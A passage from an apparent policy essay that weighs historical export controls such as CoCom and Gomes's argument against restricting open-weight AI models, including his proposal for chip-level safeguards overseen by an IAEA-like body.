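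The last precedent they cite is CoCom. It restricted machines and blueprints, while the June letter restricted access to a running service, and they consider this shift from goods to relationships legally new. It may be less new than they suggest, since the 1991 subpanel had already suggested ways to keep control over powerful computers after their sale. A clearer difference is that CoCom's members agreed on their lists together, while the June letter came from one government without warning and affected its allies as much as its rivals. Allies would have less reason to look for other suppliers if they helped decide such restrictions, and that part of CoCom's experience does seem to apply.

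Gomes draws on the experience of chip controls and reaches nearly the opposite conclusion about open-weight models from those who want to restrict them. He argues that restricting access without offering a supervised alternative moves the risk somewhere harder to see, because people turn to smuggled chips, foreign providers or unapproved tools, and officials lose what oversight they had. He cites a smuggling network that moved at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips, and a survey in which 69 per cent of cybersecurity leaders knew or suspected that employees were using forbidden AI tools.

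Like the earlier cases, this evidence shows that people evade restrictions, but it does not show that evasion cancels the benefit. Much of the chip trade stayed legal after 2022, and the survey covered the use of public tools at work, many of which run on providers' computers with the usual checks. The encryption case suggests a mixed result, since Fortify probably reached only the users who cared enough to look for it. People who badly want a forbidden use are probably the most likely to switch to unrestricted alternatives, which is a problem for a limit meant to stop determined attackers.

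Gomes proposes letting models circulate and putting the safeguards in the chips, with an international body similar in function to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites. The comparison with nuclear inspection suits chips better than model weights, because chips are physical, expensive and made in few factories, whereas inspectors cannot count copies of a file. But chips differ by generation, unlike uranium of a given kind, and millions already in use have no mechanism for checking what they run, a problem Gomes acknowledges. Until those chips wear out, anyone who wants to run an altered model can use one of them.
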